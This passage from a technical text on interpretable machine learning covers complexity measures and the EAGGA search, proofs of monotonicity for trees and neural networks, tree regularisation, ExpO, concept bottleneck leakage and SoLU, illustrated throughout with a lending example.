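
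Other policies suit a tree better than a scorecard. For example, a tree needs four leaves to approve applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, but no scorecard with one coefficient per condition can express that policy.

Formula length has a similar problem even within one family. The formulas $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ and $(1+x_1)(1+x_2) - 1$ define the same function, but the first contains seven symbols and the second contains nine. The length also depends on which operations the search counts as a single symbol. If a sine counts as one symbol, like a plus sign, a short formula can be very hard to follow.

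Theory also provides no way to equate a number of leaves with a number of coefficients. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one family of models as more interpretable than another if questions about why a model classified an input as it did take less computation to answer. Under standard assumptions, linear models and trees are both more interpretable than neural networks by this definition. Whether linear models are more interpretable than trees depends on the kind of explanation requested.

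### Measuring the function

One way around this is to measure complexity only by how a model's output depends on its inputs, regardless of how the model is written. The simplest measure is the number of features the model uses, which Karl and colleagues describe as a popular and often suitable stand-in for complexity. Molnar and colleagues add the strength of interactions between features and the complexity of each feature's own effect. All three measures work for any model that returns a numerical prediction.

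To compute the last two, they split the prediction function into a constant, one curve per feature and a remainder:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + r(x)$$

The curves are accumulated local effects (ALE), a method from *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016). At each value of feature $j$, the method finds the average slope of the prediction over the cases that have this value, then adds up the slopes along the feature's range:

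$$f_j(x_j) = \int_{z_0}^{x_j} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_j}\,\middle|\, X_j = z\right] dz - c_j$$

Here $z_0$ is the bottom of the range and $c_j$ shifts the curve so that its average is zero. Interaction strength (IAS) is the share of the variation in the predictions that the curves leave unexplained:

$$\mathrm{IAS} = \frac{\sum_i r(x^{(i)})^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x^{(i)}) - f_0\big)^2}$$

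For example, suppose a risk score is $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is the size of the loan and $x_2$ is the repayment period. The two features are independent and, after rescaling, spread evenly from −1 to 1. The slope in each feature is always 1, so the curves are $x_1$ and $x_2$. They add up to exactly $f$, so the IAS is 0.

Adding a product term gives $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$. The slope in $x_1$ becomes $1 + x_2$, so loan size has no effect for the shortest period and twice its previous effect for the longest. The average slope is still 1, so the two curves don't change, and the remainder is $x_1x_2$. The average of $x_1^2$ is $1/3$, so the curves have a combined variance of $2/3$ and the remainder has a variance of $1/9$. The IAS is therefore $\tfrac{1}{9} / \big(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{9}\big) = 1/7$, or about 0.14. If the product has a coefficient of 3 instead of 1, the IAS is 0.60.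 For the product alone, the IAS is 1 and both curves are flat, even though both features affect the output.

The IAS depends on the data as well as the model. If both features run from 0 to 1, the formula $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ has an IAS of $1/55$, or about 0.018, because the curves now account for most of the product's effect. A lender with a limit of 0.1 would accept the formula on this scale but reject it on the other.

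Main effect complexity (MEC) is roughly the number of coefficients needed to draw a feature's curve with straight segments, averaged over the features and weighted by the variance of each curve. Molnar and colleagues accept an approximation once it explains 95% of a curve's variance. In the example every curve is a straight line, so the MEC is 1 with or without the product. If $|x_1|$ replaces $x_1$, the first curve is a V, which needs two segments and scores 3. The V has a variance of only $1/12$, compared with $1/3$ for the line, so the weighted average is 1.4.

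They also estimate the number of features a model uses by sampling. The software changes one feature in a sample of cases and checks whether any prediction changes. It can miss a feature that matters for only a few cases, but it never counts an unused one. In tests on decision trees, the estimate was off by an average of 0.28 features with 10 sampled cases, 0.02 with 50 and 0 with 500.

IAS gives one figure for the whole model. Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure, can show where the interactions are because it rates single features or pairs, as *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) explains. A more recent method, which *midr* (2025) credits to Iwasawa and Matsumori, chooses the curves to minimize unexplained variation.

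IAS matters because a high value makes plots of single features unreliable. When Molnar and colleagues fitted three kinds of model to the same simulated data, the average curve represented individual cases less well as the IAS rose. But a high IAS doesn't make a model hard to read. On a dataset about superconductors, a random forest using 81 features had an IAS of 0.25, and a decision tree of depth two had 0.22, even though such a tree has at most four leaves and can be read without any plots. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure and can be large for short trees.

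They also searched for models that minimised both prediction error and the three measures. The search covered six families of models that predicted the quality of 4,870 white wines on a ten-point scale, and it returned 27 trade-offs. The most accurate model was off by 0.41 points on average and had an IAS of 0.64. The most accurate model with an IAS of at most 0.2 was off by 0.52 points, and the most accurate one whose curves were all straight lines was off by 0.58.

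### AutoxgboostMC

*Multi-Objective Automatic Machine Learning with AutoxgboostMC* (Pfisterer, Coors and colleagues, 2019) describes a search system with the three measures built in. The system tunes only XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. After training a candidate, the system also scores it with only the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of its trees, which yields simpler candidates without further training.

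To trace the Pareto front, the system draws random weights and minimises the largest weighted objective plus a small multiple of the sum of all the weighted objectives. This can find models that no weighted sum can select. In the earlier example, model B had an error of 0.15 and ten features, but no weight per feature led the weighted sum to select it. If each feature counts as 0.015 of error, the larger of the two terms is 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.18 for C, so B is selected.

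The published demonstration predicted people's incomes, minimising both the error and the gap between men and women in F1 score, a summary of accuracy. It did not use the interpretability measures. On new data, the model from an ordinary search for accuracy alone had a gap of 0.038. All but one of the 11 models on the front had a larger gap, and the exception was wrong for 24% of people. Several of the 11 had shown no gap on the validation data.

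### EAGGA

The fullest test of a search guided by counts comes from Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*. Their system, EAGGA, minimises prediction error and three shares:

- NF, the share of the available features that the model uses. A feature counts if changing it alone can change a prediction.
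- NI, the share of all feature pairs that interact. Features $j$ and $k$ do not interact if the model is a sum of two functions, one that ignores $j$ and one that ignores $k$.
- NNM, the share of features with a non-monotone effect, meaning that an increase in the feature sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it.

If income interacts with debt, and debt with the repayment period, EAGGA also counts income and the repayment period as an interacting pair. Interactions among three or more features therefore add more to its interaction count.

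The risk score from before shows how the two sets of measures differ:

| Risk score | IAS | NF | NI | NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2 + 3x_1x_2$ | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

NI does not depend on an interaction's strength, so a product term with a coefficient of 0.01 would also give an NI of 1, with an IAS of practically zero. In the last row, the slope in $x_1$ is $1 + 3x_2$, which is negative when $x_2$ is below $-1/3$, so a larger loan lowers the predicted risk for those applicants. NNM detects this, although the average curve rises steadily.

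**Grouping the features.** A search could treat each feature, each pair of features and each monotonicity constraint as a separate switch. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so there are about $10^{57}$ ways to allow or forbid interactions. Many settings would also be inconsistent, such as one that excludes a feature but allows it to interact with others.

EAGGA sorts the features into groups instead. One group holds the unused features. Features in any other group may interact with each other but not with features outside it, and each of these groups is either free or monotone as a whole. A lender's candidate model might leave out postcode, put income and debt in a monotone group, and put repayment period and type of employment in a free one. For 20 features, there are about $5 \times 10^{14}$ groupings, even before choosing which groups are monotone. That is still far too many to try,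 but every grouping defines a valid model.

The features in a group share one monotonicity constraint because an interaction with an unconstrained feature could undo a monotone effect. Income and debt affect risk in opposite directions, so EAGGA reverses the sign of one of them so that "monotone" can always mean "increasing".

**The evolutionary steps.** The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Create 100 candidates, using quick tests on the data to favour promising groups. One test rates how informative each feature is, another how much each pair would add to a model without interactions, and a third how consistently the outcome rises or falls with each feature.
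2. Pick parents by drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one. A candidate is better if it is closer to the Pareto front or, in a tie, if it has fewer close neighbours there.
3. Produce ten offspring. With probability 0.7, EAGGA mixes the parents' training settings and copies groups from one parent into the other. If the copied group is {3} and the other parent has {1, 2, 3}, the child gets {3} and {1, 2}. With probability 0.3, it changes some settings, moves some features to other groups and redraws some constraints.
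4. Train the offspring and score them by five-fold cross-validation. EAGGA then looks at which features and interactions each model really used, and corrects its groups to match.
5. Keep the best 100 of the 110 candidates and return to step 2.

For tree-based models, EAGGA computes NF and NI from the splits in all the trees, without sampling. These counts can be slightly too high, because two splits on the same path may have effects that simply add up. Accuracy is an estimate. NNM comes from the training configuration, so a feature counts as monotone only if EAGGA constrained XGBoost to make it monotone. Schneider and colleagues chose this because tests of monotonicity can be wrong, and people who want monotonicity usually want a guarantee. As a result, a feature whose effect happens to be monotone still counts as non-monotone if the model was trained without that constraint.

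### The test on 20 tasks

Schneider and colleagues ran EAGGA with XGBoost on 20 public two-class datasets, ten times per dataset with different random seeds. They compared it with four other methods: an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one curve per feature and a limited number of pairwise terms; an elastic net, which is a linear model that pushes many coefficients to zero; a random forest; and ordinary XGBoost. They left the random forest untuned and tuned the other three for accuracy alone. They gave each method eight hours on one processor and held out a third of the data for testing.

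The table shows how often EAGGA's front contained a model that dominated the rival's on accuracy and the three shares. The second column comes from a version of EAGGA that limits trees to depth two.

| Rival | Dominated by EAGGA | Dominated by EAGGA, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 46% | 36% |
| Elastic net | 30% | 28% |
| Random forest | 81% | 74% |
| XGBoost | 40% | 31% |

The four competing methods together never dominated EAGGA's whole front, but this test was much easier for EAGGA to pass because one undominated model was enough.

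The percentages depend heavily on how the rivals were scored. Schneider and colleagues set NNM equal to NF for the EBM, the forest and ordinary XGBoost, because none of them had monotonicity constraints. A forest that uses every feature and every interaction gets the worst possible value on all three shares, so EAGGA only has to match its accuracy. The 81% therefore shows mostly that an untuned forest's accuracy is easy to match. The 40% for XGBoost is more impressive, because XGBoost's whole budget went into accuracy. The elastic net was the hardest to dominate because its NI and NNM are always zero, so EAGGA had to match its accuracy with a model that had no interactions and only monotone effects.

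The EBM was at a disadvantage in two ways. On nine of the tasks, evaluating its first settings sometimes took longer than the eight hours, so it had to run with its defaults. It also could not accept monotonicity constraints in 2023. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the EBM now can, so the 46% might be lower today.

In one dataset, the models predict high-ozone days from 72 measurements. Ordinary XGBoost used all 72 features and reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.915. EAGGA's most accurate model reached 0.906 with 31 features, and another of its models reached 0.878 with five features, no interactions and one non-monotone effect. A user could choose between the two, knowing how much accuracy the smaller model loses. Of the four competing methods, EAGGA dominated only the random forest on this dataset.

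Schneider and colleagues also gave an ordinary multi-objective search the same four objectives but no control over features, interactions or constraints. EAGGA usually found the better Pareto front, and did worse only on datasets with few features. When they switched off EAGGA's initial tests of the data, it started much worse but usually caught up.

### Testing and proving monotonicity

Monotonicity matters to the loan officer because, if predicted risk never rises with income, the advice "a higher income would help" cannot be false for any applicant. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that regulation imposes monotonicity constraints in credit scoring and insurance pricing.

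A model trained on monotone data can still be non-monotone. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give an example with five loan applicants, among whom a longer current contract never comes with a smaller loan. A small decision tree fits all five perfectly. But for an applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars and no children, it predicts a high loan if the contract length is 9 and a medium one if it is 10.

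Their method looks for such cases in models whose inner workings are unknown. It trains a decision tree to imitate the model, and a solver searches the tree for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. The method then tries that pair on the real model, where a violation proves that the model is not monotone. If the solver finds no pair, only the tree is certain to be monotone, and assuming the same of the model would be the kind of error that Schneider and colleagues wanted to avoid.

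A solver can check a tree-based model directly. An ensemble of trees divides the inputs into finitely many boxes and gives the same prediction everywhere inside a box, so the solver can either find a violation or prove that none exists. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) used a solver to confirm that XGBoost models trained with monotonicity constraints on a simple artificial dataset were monotone, which supports EAGGA's reliance on the configuration.

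Kumar applied a solver to models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, trained on 7,291 sites in Christchurch. One of the four requirements was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. An unconstrained XGBoost model was 82.5% accurate but violated this requirement. A constrained version met it but was only 69.3% accurate, and it still violated the other three. One of those forbids predicting sliding at sites that have weak shaking and are far from any slope or riverbank. A constraint on single features can't express this rule because it involves two features at once. None of Kumar's 33 models met all four requirements with an accuracy above 80%.

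Neural networks are harder to make monotone because ordinary networks have no setting for it. Forcing all the weights to be non-negative works, but a network with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can then represent only convex functions, whose slopes never decrease. Penalising negative slopes during training is an alternative, but it does not guarantee monotonicity.

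Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, combine a penalty with a proof. They train a network with a penalty on negative slopes at 1,024 random points per training step. Then they compute the smallest slope anywhere in the permitted range of inputs. If it is negative, they multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, the smallest slope is

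$$U = \min_{x,\,\ell} \; \sum_i z_i\, a_i w_{i\ell}$$

where $\ell$ runs over the features that should be monotone and $z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is active at $x$ and 0 otherwise. The network is monotone if $U \geq 0$. Because each $z_i$ is either 0 or 1 and everything else is linear, this is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem with good commercial solvers.

For $x$ between 0 and 1, the function $f(x) = 2\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 0.5)$ has slope 2 up to $x = 0.5$ and slope 1 after it, so $U = 1$ and the function is monotone despite its negative weight. A rule that forbids negative weights would exclude it. In one of the networks that Liu, Han and colleagues certified, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotone input to the output had a negative product of weights.

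They also show why plots are a poor substitute for proof. In a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they found a person whose predicted risk rose, as it should, with each of four features when these varied one at a time, but lowering several of them together also raised the risk.

On half a million consumer loans, they required the predicted risk of default to rise with bankruptcies and debt-to-income ratio, and to fall with credit score, income and length of employment. The certified network was 65.2% accurate, compared with 63.7% for XGBoost with the same constraints and 65.1% for a network with non-negative weights. On this dataset, the certified network's wider choice of functions barely improved accuracy over non-negative weights.

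The proof took less than four seconds with 100 units in the first layer on a 48-core computer. Liu, Han and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical for around 1,000 units. They handle deeper networks by cutting them into two-layer blocks and proving each block monotone, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. It describes networks that are monotone by construction as a reasonable response.

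Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) prove in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that ReLU networks with at least four layers can approximate any monotone function if their weights are non-positive instead of non-negative. Constraining the weights is a big advantage in a search over many candidates, because every candidate is monotone before training and none needs a solver.

### Models with low counts that are hard to read

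Schneider and colleagues warn that a model with low NF, NI and NNM can still be complex and need not be interpretable in itself. They expect it to be much easier to explain afterwards, for example with ALE curves. They also say experts must check whether the groups make sense, since EAGGA cannot guarantee that they do.

A model can have low counts and still be hard to read. Their search space allows up to 5,000 trees, each up to 20 levels deep. A model that uses one feature with a monotone effect has an NI and NNM of zero and the lowest NF of any model that uses the data at all, but it could be a step function with thousands of uneven steps. MEC might not reveal this either, because it leaves out deviations that make up less than 5% of a curve's variance. An officer could plot the function and see that risk falls with income, but couldn't work out an applicant's score from the trees by hand.

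A recent alternative is to count what a reader would have to look at. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes CALM, a model that starts with one curve per feature and can split a curve into several according to the values of other features. It could therefore show separate curves for self-employed and salaried applicants when repayment period has opposite effects on them that cancel out in an average curve. On classification tasks, CALM added 7.9 curves on average, while a version of the EBM added 15.2 pairwise terms and a neural model of the same type added 97.7. A pairwise term is a surface over two features, so these counts, like those of leaves and coefficients, are not directly comparable. A lender could not tell from them whether its officers would find eight more curves easier to read than fifteen surfaces.

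## Constraining neural networks to be explainable

Counting a neural network's parts reveals little about how explainable it is, because none of its weights corresponds to a fact about an applicant. Researchers have instead constrained things a person might be able to read: an explanation of the network, a layer of named concepts inside it, its neurons, or its connections. Each constraint needs its own measure, and most of these measures give good scores to some networks that are no easier to understand.

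### Penalising the size of a mimicking tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, train a network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. This method, tree regularisation, minimises

$$\sum_{n} \text{loss}\big(y_n, \hat{y}(x_n, W)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. To compute $\Omega(W)$, the software turns the network's predictions into yes-or-no answers and fits a decision tree to them. It then counts how many tests an average case goes through on its way to a leaf. Wu and colleagues prefer this average path length to the number of nodes because a person who checks a prediction follows only one path. The 20-leaf tree for the "three of five conditions" lending policy, for example, has an average path of only about 4.1 tests if applicants meet each condition half the time.

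Neural networks learn by following a gradient, but a tree changes in jumps as the weights change, so $\Omega$ has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network to predict the path length from the weights, and use the gradient of its prediction. This network learns from the main network's weights in recent rounds of training and from random weights, and they compute the true path length for each. On a speech task they retrained the small network once every 25 rounds, which added about 4% to the training time.

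In one test, the networks predicted outcomes such as death or the need for a ventilator for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. At average path lengths between 2 and 10, tree regularisation gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than standard penalties on weight size. It also usually did better than decision trees trained directly on the data.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because it combines the network's accuracy with the tree's path length. For a decision tree trained on the data, both measurements describe the same model. Here the network makes the decision and the person reads the tree, and across twelve prediction tasks the network and tree agreed on only 81% to 93% of test cases. If a lender's tree agreed with its network 90% of the time, the tree would recommend the opposite decision for one applicant in ten. Even when the network and tree agree, they may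 reach the decision in different ways.

A sepsis specialist found that the trees helped him judge whether to trust the network. The ventilator tree made sense to him because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital oddly gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues took this as a hint that the data lacked important variables. But some of the odd branches may have been errors of the tree, because when they measured agreement between tree and network on a smaller network, it was lowest for this outcome, at 81%.

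*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) adds a version of tree regularization for cases where a single tree imitates the network poorly. This version uses a separate small tree for each of several regions that people define in advance. For example, a lender could have one tree for salaried applicants and another for the self-employed.

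### Training for faithful local explanations

A local explanation is a simple function, usually linear, that approximates the model near a single case. A loan officer could use one to explain a single refusal, without needing a tree for the whole network. LIME, a popular program, produces local explanations for any finished model but doesn't guarantee that the approximation will be good. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) presents ExpO, which trains the network to be easier to approximate.

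They use two measures. If $f$ is the model, $g$ the explanation at case $x$, and $N_x$ a distribution of similar cases, the fidelity error is

$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\big]$$

The other measure is stability, the average squared change in the explanation's coefficients from $x$ to the similar cases. Lower values are better for both. ExpO adds an estimate of one of these measures to the training loss. For fidelity, it draws random points around each training case, computes the network's predictions there, fits a linear approximation to them and uses the approximation's average squared error as the penalty.

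The result depends on how far the points lie from the case. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2$, and the points follow a normal distribution around the case with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best linear approximation then has an error of $2\sigma^4$, which is 0.0002 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.125 for $\sigma = 0.5$. Plumb and colleagues rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of one, then trained with $\sigma = 0.5$ and tested with $\sigma = 0.1$, so their test scores apply to small changes. An applicant who would have to halve their debt to get the loan may well fall outside the region where anyone had checked the explanation.

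On seven regression datasets, the fidelity penalty often improved the explanation scores by more than half and rarely by less than a quarter. Prediction error fell on three of them and stayed about the same on the rest.

Plumb and colleagues then tested whether people benefited. Participants recruited online had to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, with a new explanation after every change. The 54 whose results counted needed 8.00 changes on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Of these participants, 28 found ExpO's explanations more useful, 11 found the ordinary network's more useful and 15 had no preference. This is good evidence that, at least for this task, explanations with higher fidelity are still more useful when the network has been trained to increase fidelity.

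The task resembles telling a refused applicant what to change, but it is easier. The interface hid the feature names and treated every change as equally practical, whereas a real applicant can pay off a credit card but can't become ten years older. Plumb and colleagues also warn that local explanations can still be deliberately manipulated and may lead people to trust a model too much.

ExpO and tree regularisation can also conflict. Plumb and colleagues point out that LIME has difficulty explaining small decision trees, because no straight line fits well near a threshold where a tree's output jumps. Conversely, a linear model has perfect local fidelity, but a tree needs many tests to approximate a sloping boundary. The lender would have to decide which kind of explanation its officers need before choosing a penalty.

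### Searching over architectures

Both penalties shape the weights of a network whose architecture is already fixed. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, search for the architecture itself, with accuracy as one objective and a score they call introspectability as the other. To compute the score, the software shows the network validation images of each class and averages the activations of all its layers. This gives one long vector $\bar{\Phi}^{(c)}$ for each class $c$. For $N_C$ classes, the score is the average distance between pairs of these vectors:

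$$\frac{1}{\binom{N_C}{2}} \sum_{c<k} D\big(\bar{\Phi}^{(c)}, \bar{\Phi}^{(k)}\big)$$

where $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. A high score means that the network responds to cats, say, quite differently from the way it responds to trucks. Carmichael and colleagues intend it for technical users.

An evolutionary Pareto search over 15,625 encodings of small image-recognition networks raised the highest introspectability on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, from 0.328 in a search for accuracy alone to 0.552. The highest accuracy was about the same in both searches, 87.7% and 87.9%, but the most accurate network was not the most introspectable one. On a harder set with 120 classes, the highest introspectability rose only from 0.301 to 0.317.

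The score has two serious weaknesses, which Carmichael and colleagues report. Some networks with high introspectability predicted no better than chance, because a network can separate the classes internally without labeling them correctly. Anyone who can edit the network can also raise the score by adding blocks that don't affect the output, because the formula counts their activations too.

In the experiment, networks with high scores were better at detecting wrong labels after 20% of the data was deliberately mislabelled. But the detection method used distances between activations and class averages, which is almost the same quantity that the search had maximised. Nobody tried to understand any of the networks, so the experiment is better evidence that they can help clean data than that they are explainable.

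A recent successor, *Bi-NAS* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), searches 72 architectures for product recommendation and minimises only prediction error, leaving explainability out of the search objective. Each architecture weighs the product features that a customer mentions in reviews, such as price or quality, and a language model then turns the matching features into a sentence that explains the recommendation. After the search, the researchers compared the features named in the explanations with those the customer had praised in a review of the product. For videos, 13.7% of the named features matched, compared with 11.9% for an earlier model with a fixed architecture and 0.7% for random features. The test can't measure fidelity, because a match shows that the explanation names something the customer likes, but not that the network recommended the product for that reason.

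### Forcing predictions through named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network of the form $f(g(x))$ whose intermediate values people can read. The first half, $g$, turns the input into values for concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray. The second half, $f$, predicts the outcome, such as the severity of arthritis, from those values alone. A lender could use "stable employment" and "heavy existing debt" as concepts. A loan officer could then see which concept led to a refusal and correct any value the network got wrong.

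The data must contain a true value $c$ for each concept as well as the outcome $y$. There are three ways to train the network:

- **Independent training** fits $g$ to the true concepts and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the outcome from the true concepts.
- **Sequential training** fits $g$ in the same way, but then fits $f$ to the values that $g$ produces.
- **Joint training** fits both halves together by minimising the sum over all cases of $\mathcal{L}_t\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c\big(g(x), c\big)$, where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the error on the outcome and $\mathcal{L}_c$ the error on the concepts.

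The natural measure of success is concept accuracy, the share of concepts that $g$ predicts correctly. With any of the three methods, the networks in the 2020 paper predicted the outcome about as well as an ordinary network, so they seemed to offer explainability with almost no loss in predictive performance.

### How concept values leak

A network can have perfect concept accuracy and still use a concept to carry something else. Concept values are usually soft, meaning that $g$ gives a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose the lender has a single concept, "stable employment", and joint training arrives at these values:

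| | Will repay | Will default |
|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unstable job | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If a value above 0.5 counts as "stable", every concept prediction is correct. But $f$ can also use the exact values to predict who will repay, because 0.9 and 0.2 mean "repay" and 0.8 and 0.1 mean "default". The concept values then carry information about the outcome that the concept itself does not contain, which is called leakage.

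The joint loss encourages this leak. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for probabilities, and equal numbers in all four groups, these values raise the concept error by about 0.06 per applicant compared with using 0.9 and 0.1 throughout. Having a stable job does not predict repayment in this example, so the error on the outcome is 0.69 without the leak and almost zero with it.

Correcting a concept can then have absurd effects. Suppose the network refuses an applicant whose job has the value 0.8. The officer confirms that the job is stable and changes the value to 1. Because 1 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.8, $f$ will probably approve the loan, even though the network never classed the job as unstable.

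Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) looked for leakage in networks that grade arthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays. They gave each network only one of ten concepts that doctors use for grading. If the bottleneck works, such a network should do about as well as a model that receives only the true value of that concept. The table gives the typical error in the predicted grade (root mean square error).

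| Model | Range over the ten single concepts | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the choice of concept hardly affected the error. Predicting the grade from the tenth concept alone gave an error of 0.80 with the concept's true value but only 0.44 with the network's value, almost as low as with all ten concepts. The single number in the bottleneck must have encoded a good estimate of the grade itself, whichever concept it was supposed to represent. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. With all ten concepts, it increased the error by just 0.02, which would be acceptable to a lender that wants to tell applicants the truth.

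Margeloiu and colleagues also took a network that identifies bird species and checked which parts of a photograph it uses to predict each concept. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, showed that its prediction of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and that its prediction of "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. This evidence is weaker, partly because they suspect that saliency maps may be unsuitable for the purpose. The dataset also gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network can infer the leg colour by recognising the species from its head.

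Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) classified images of handwritten digits as odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", which is useless for the task. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a working bottleneck should have led to 50% accuracy. However, when they trained $g$ first, without any information about odd and even, and then trained $f$ on its output, the accuracy was 69%.

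This happens because a soft value depends on how much an image resembles a 4, and different digits resemble a 4 to different degrees, so the values preserve part of the layout of the data. The "is a 4" values closely followed the direction in which the images vary most, and an image's position along that direction is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. The arthritis results show a weak sign of the same effect, where sequential training had a lower error than the true concept value for nine of the ten concepts.

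In another experiment, the outcome was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the network's bottleneck included only two of them. Given the true values of those two, the best possible AUC is 0.875, because the missing concept decides the outcome when exactly one of them is present. The jointly trained network reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, even though the concepts were independent.

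Mahinpei and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add an unlabelled value to the bottleneck to hold the missing concept, but the network did not reliably use it for that, and the named concepts remained mixed. The second was concept whitening, which forces the concept representations to be uncorrelated. This fails because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as $x$ and $x^2$ do when $x$ is symmetric around zero.

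### Measuring and repairing leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect any of this. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measures based on mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $\hat{c}_j$ is the network's value for concept $j$, there is leakage from the task when

$$I(\hat{c}_j; y) > I(c_j; y)$$

In the stable job example, the true concept contains no information about repayment but the network's value contains one bit, so the leakage is one bit. A similar comparison between pairs of concepts detects leakage from one concept into another, as in the missing concept experiment. A search could limit both kinds of leakage.

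The simplest fix is to pass on only a hard "yes" or "no" for each concept. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), networks with soft values classified well on artificial datasets whose concepts contained no information about the outcome. With hard values, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should with uninformative concepts. Hard values discard the network's uncertainty, so the paper also runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averages the hard results. This restored some accuracy on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered.

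Whether hard values completely solve the problem depends partly on how leakage is defined. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats models with hard concepts as free of leakage by definition, since the concepts are learned without reference to the task and transmit only yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases, so a lender with a long list of concepts can't assume that the useful information lies in their meanings.

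*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) keeps soft values but adds a penalty to the training loss. Ordinary training requires each value to predict its concept, but doesn't stop it from containing other information about the input. The penalty discourages this extra information. In the lender's example, it would push 0.9 and 0.8 together, because both stand for a stable job.

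All these repairs can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, because leakage was supplying the missing information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues in favour of leakage. But the bottleneck was meant to prevent a loan officer from being given an accurate prediction with a false reason. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest, more usefully, that experts look for concepts that are missing or too coarse when soft values predict the outcome much better than hard ones.

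### Making neurons sparse

Concept bottlenecks require people to name the concepts beforehand, which is hardly possible for a language model that deals with every subject. An alternative is to make the network's own parts easier to name. The main obstacle is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

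Researchers at Anthropic tried to discourage this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) by changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. If a layer's inputs form the vector $x$, the new function, SoLU, is

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

where softmax turns the inputs into positive shares that add up to one, with much larger shares for larger inputs. In a layer of four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), whereas (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A concept that relies on one neuron gets through almost intact, and one spread evenly over four loses three quarters of its strength.

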